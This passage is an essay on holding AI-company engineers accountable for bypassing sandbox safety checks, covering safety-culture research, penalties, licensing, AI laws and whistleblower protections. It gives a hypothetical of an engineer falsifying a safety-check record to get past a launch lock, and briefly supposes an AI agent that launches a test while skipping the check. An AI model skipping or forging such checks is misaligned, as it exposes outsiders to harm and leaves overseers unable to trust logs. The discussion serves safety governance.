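Dobbe lists four things a person or machine needs to control a process safely: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it works. In the 2026 incidents, the staff had the first two, but they wrongly believed the sandboxes were sealed and could not see that they were online. A threat of suspension would have given the staff a stronger motive to be careful without correcting that belief, although it might have prompted someone to check.

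Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. Kroll and colleagues argue that the technology industry often has the same conditions, including constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news. They think investigators should generally assume people acted in good faith on the information they had.

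They object to leaving safety to "front-line developers", and want companies to give safety staff senior positions and reward people who look for problems. They also describe how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX aircraft before a series of fatal crashes. An engineer whose bonus depends on how fast he runs tests faces similar pressure on a smaller scale. His company would be sending mixed messages if it rewarded him for fast results but suspended him for skipping safety procedures to get them.

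Kroll and colleagues cite Wachter and Pronovost for the "no blame" orientation, although their 2009 article set out to limit it. Kroll and colleagues' own principles allow some discipline. They count "following procedures even when they seem unnecessary" as part of maintenance, and they say good faith should "generally" be assumed, which allows for exceptions. They do not explain what a company should do about someone who has a workable procedure, knows the reason for it and still refuses to follow it.

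### The best case for a penalty

Suppose a company's launch system blocks a launch until a safety check is recorded, and an engineer edits a configuration file so that the system records a check that never took place. His manager warns him, and he does it again the following month.

The engineer's false record is much easier to judge than a doctor's missed hand cleanings, because nobody falsifies a record by forgetting, and few colleagues would have done the same after a warning. He has also left other people unprotected, because the security team now believes his sandbox is sealed. The people he puts at risk work for other companies, did not agree to his tests and cannot protect themselves. Reason's point about habitual rule-benders also applies, since colleagues who wait for the check will see him finish first.

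The obvious penalty is to withdraw the engineer's permission to launch hacking tests. This resembles suspending a surgeon's privileges but does less damage, because he can still do other work and no patient has to wait for an operation. The company can restore his access once he agrees to follow the rule, and then monitor his launches. Dismissal makes sense if he keeps falsifying records, because the company can't rely on its logs while it employs someone who forges them.

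The engineer might still have a defence. If the lock wrongly blocked half of his tests and nobody answered his complaints, the fault would be largely his managers'. If his manager told him to get the results by morning whatever it took, she should face the panel before he does. The panel should also ask whether other engineers use the same trick, because if most of them do, the lock is probably badly designed.

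AI companies, like hospitals, should not punish mistakes that people report themselves. If an engineer discovers that he left a sandbox connected to the internet last week, the company needs him to say so before outsiders are hurt.

The comparison with medicine may become less useful as AI takes over more of the work. Redwood Research expects human oversight to become "spread thin" as companies hand more of their development to AI systems. If an AI agent launches the test and skips the check, the company has no engineer to suspend for skipping it. The company could still hold an engineer responsible for giving the agent permission to bypass the lock, but for most such failures it would have to fix the agent or the lock.

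### Laws, licences and whistleblowers

The main laws on advanced AI penalise companies and set no fine for an employee who skips a check. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

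Prosecutors can charge individuals, as they charged the nurse RaDonda Vaught. But the main American hacking statute largely targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An engineer who launched a test without checking the sandbox would probably not have intended the model to break into anything.

AI engineers usually need no licence, so no board can bar them from their work as Tennessee's nursing board could bar Vaught from nursing in the state. American states license professional engineers, but few software engineers apply. The national body that writes the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years. An engineer dismissed for forging safety records could therefore start work at a competitor the next week, and the new employer would have no equivalent of the National Practitioner Data Bank to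 check.

Professional codes do little to hold AI engineers to safety procedures. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computing professionals, has a code of ethics under which members should avoid harm and report signs of dangerous systems. The association can expel a member who breaks the code, but people don't have to be members to work on AI.

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so a company can dismiss an engineer without the notice and hearing that hospitals normally give physicians before revoking their privileges. AI companies therefore don't need new legal powers to punish persistent violators, but engineers have to rely on their employers to adopt fair procedures voluntarily.

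Colleagues who report a violation have only partial legal protection. The California act forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports that the company has violated the act, and their reports of specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

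A sandbox left online might expose a few hundred customer records, far below the catastrophic threshold. But if the company's published framework promises isolation checks, skipping them could put the company in violation, and a report of the violation would be protected. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. Someone who reports a breach of a purely internal rule may have no statutory protection.

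European law goes further. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of violations of the act, and those rules cover contractors and job applicants as well as employees. But they don't cover every breach of a company's own procedures, so an AI company that wants engineers to report a colleague who bypasses the lock will have to promise its own protection to those who do.
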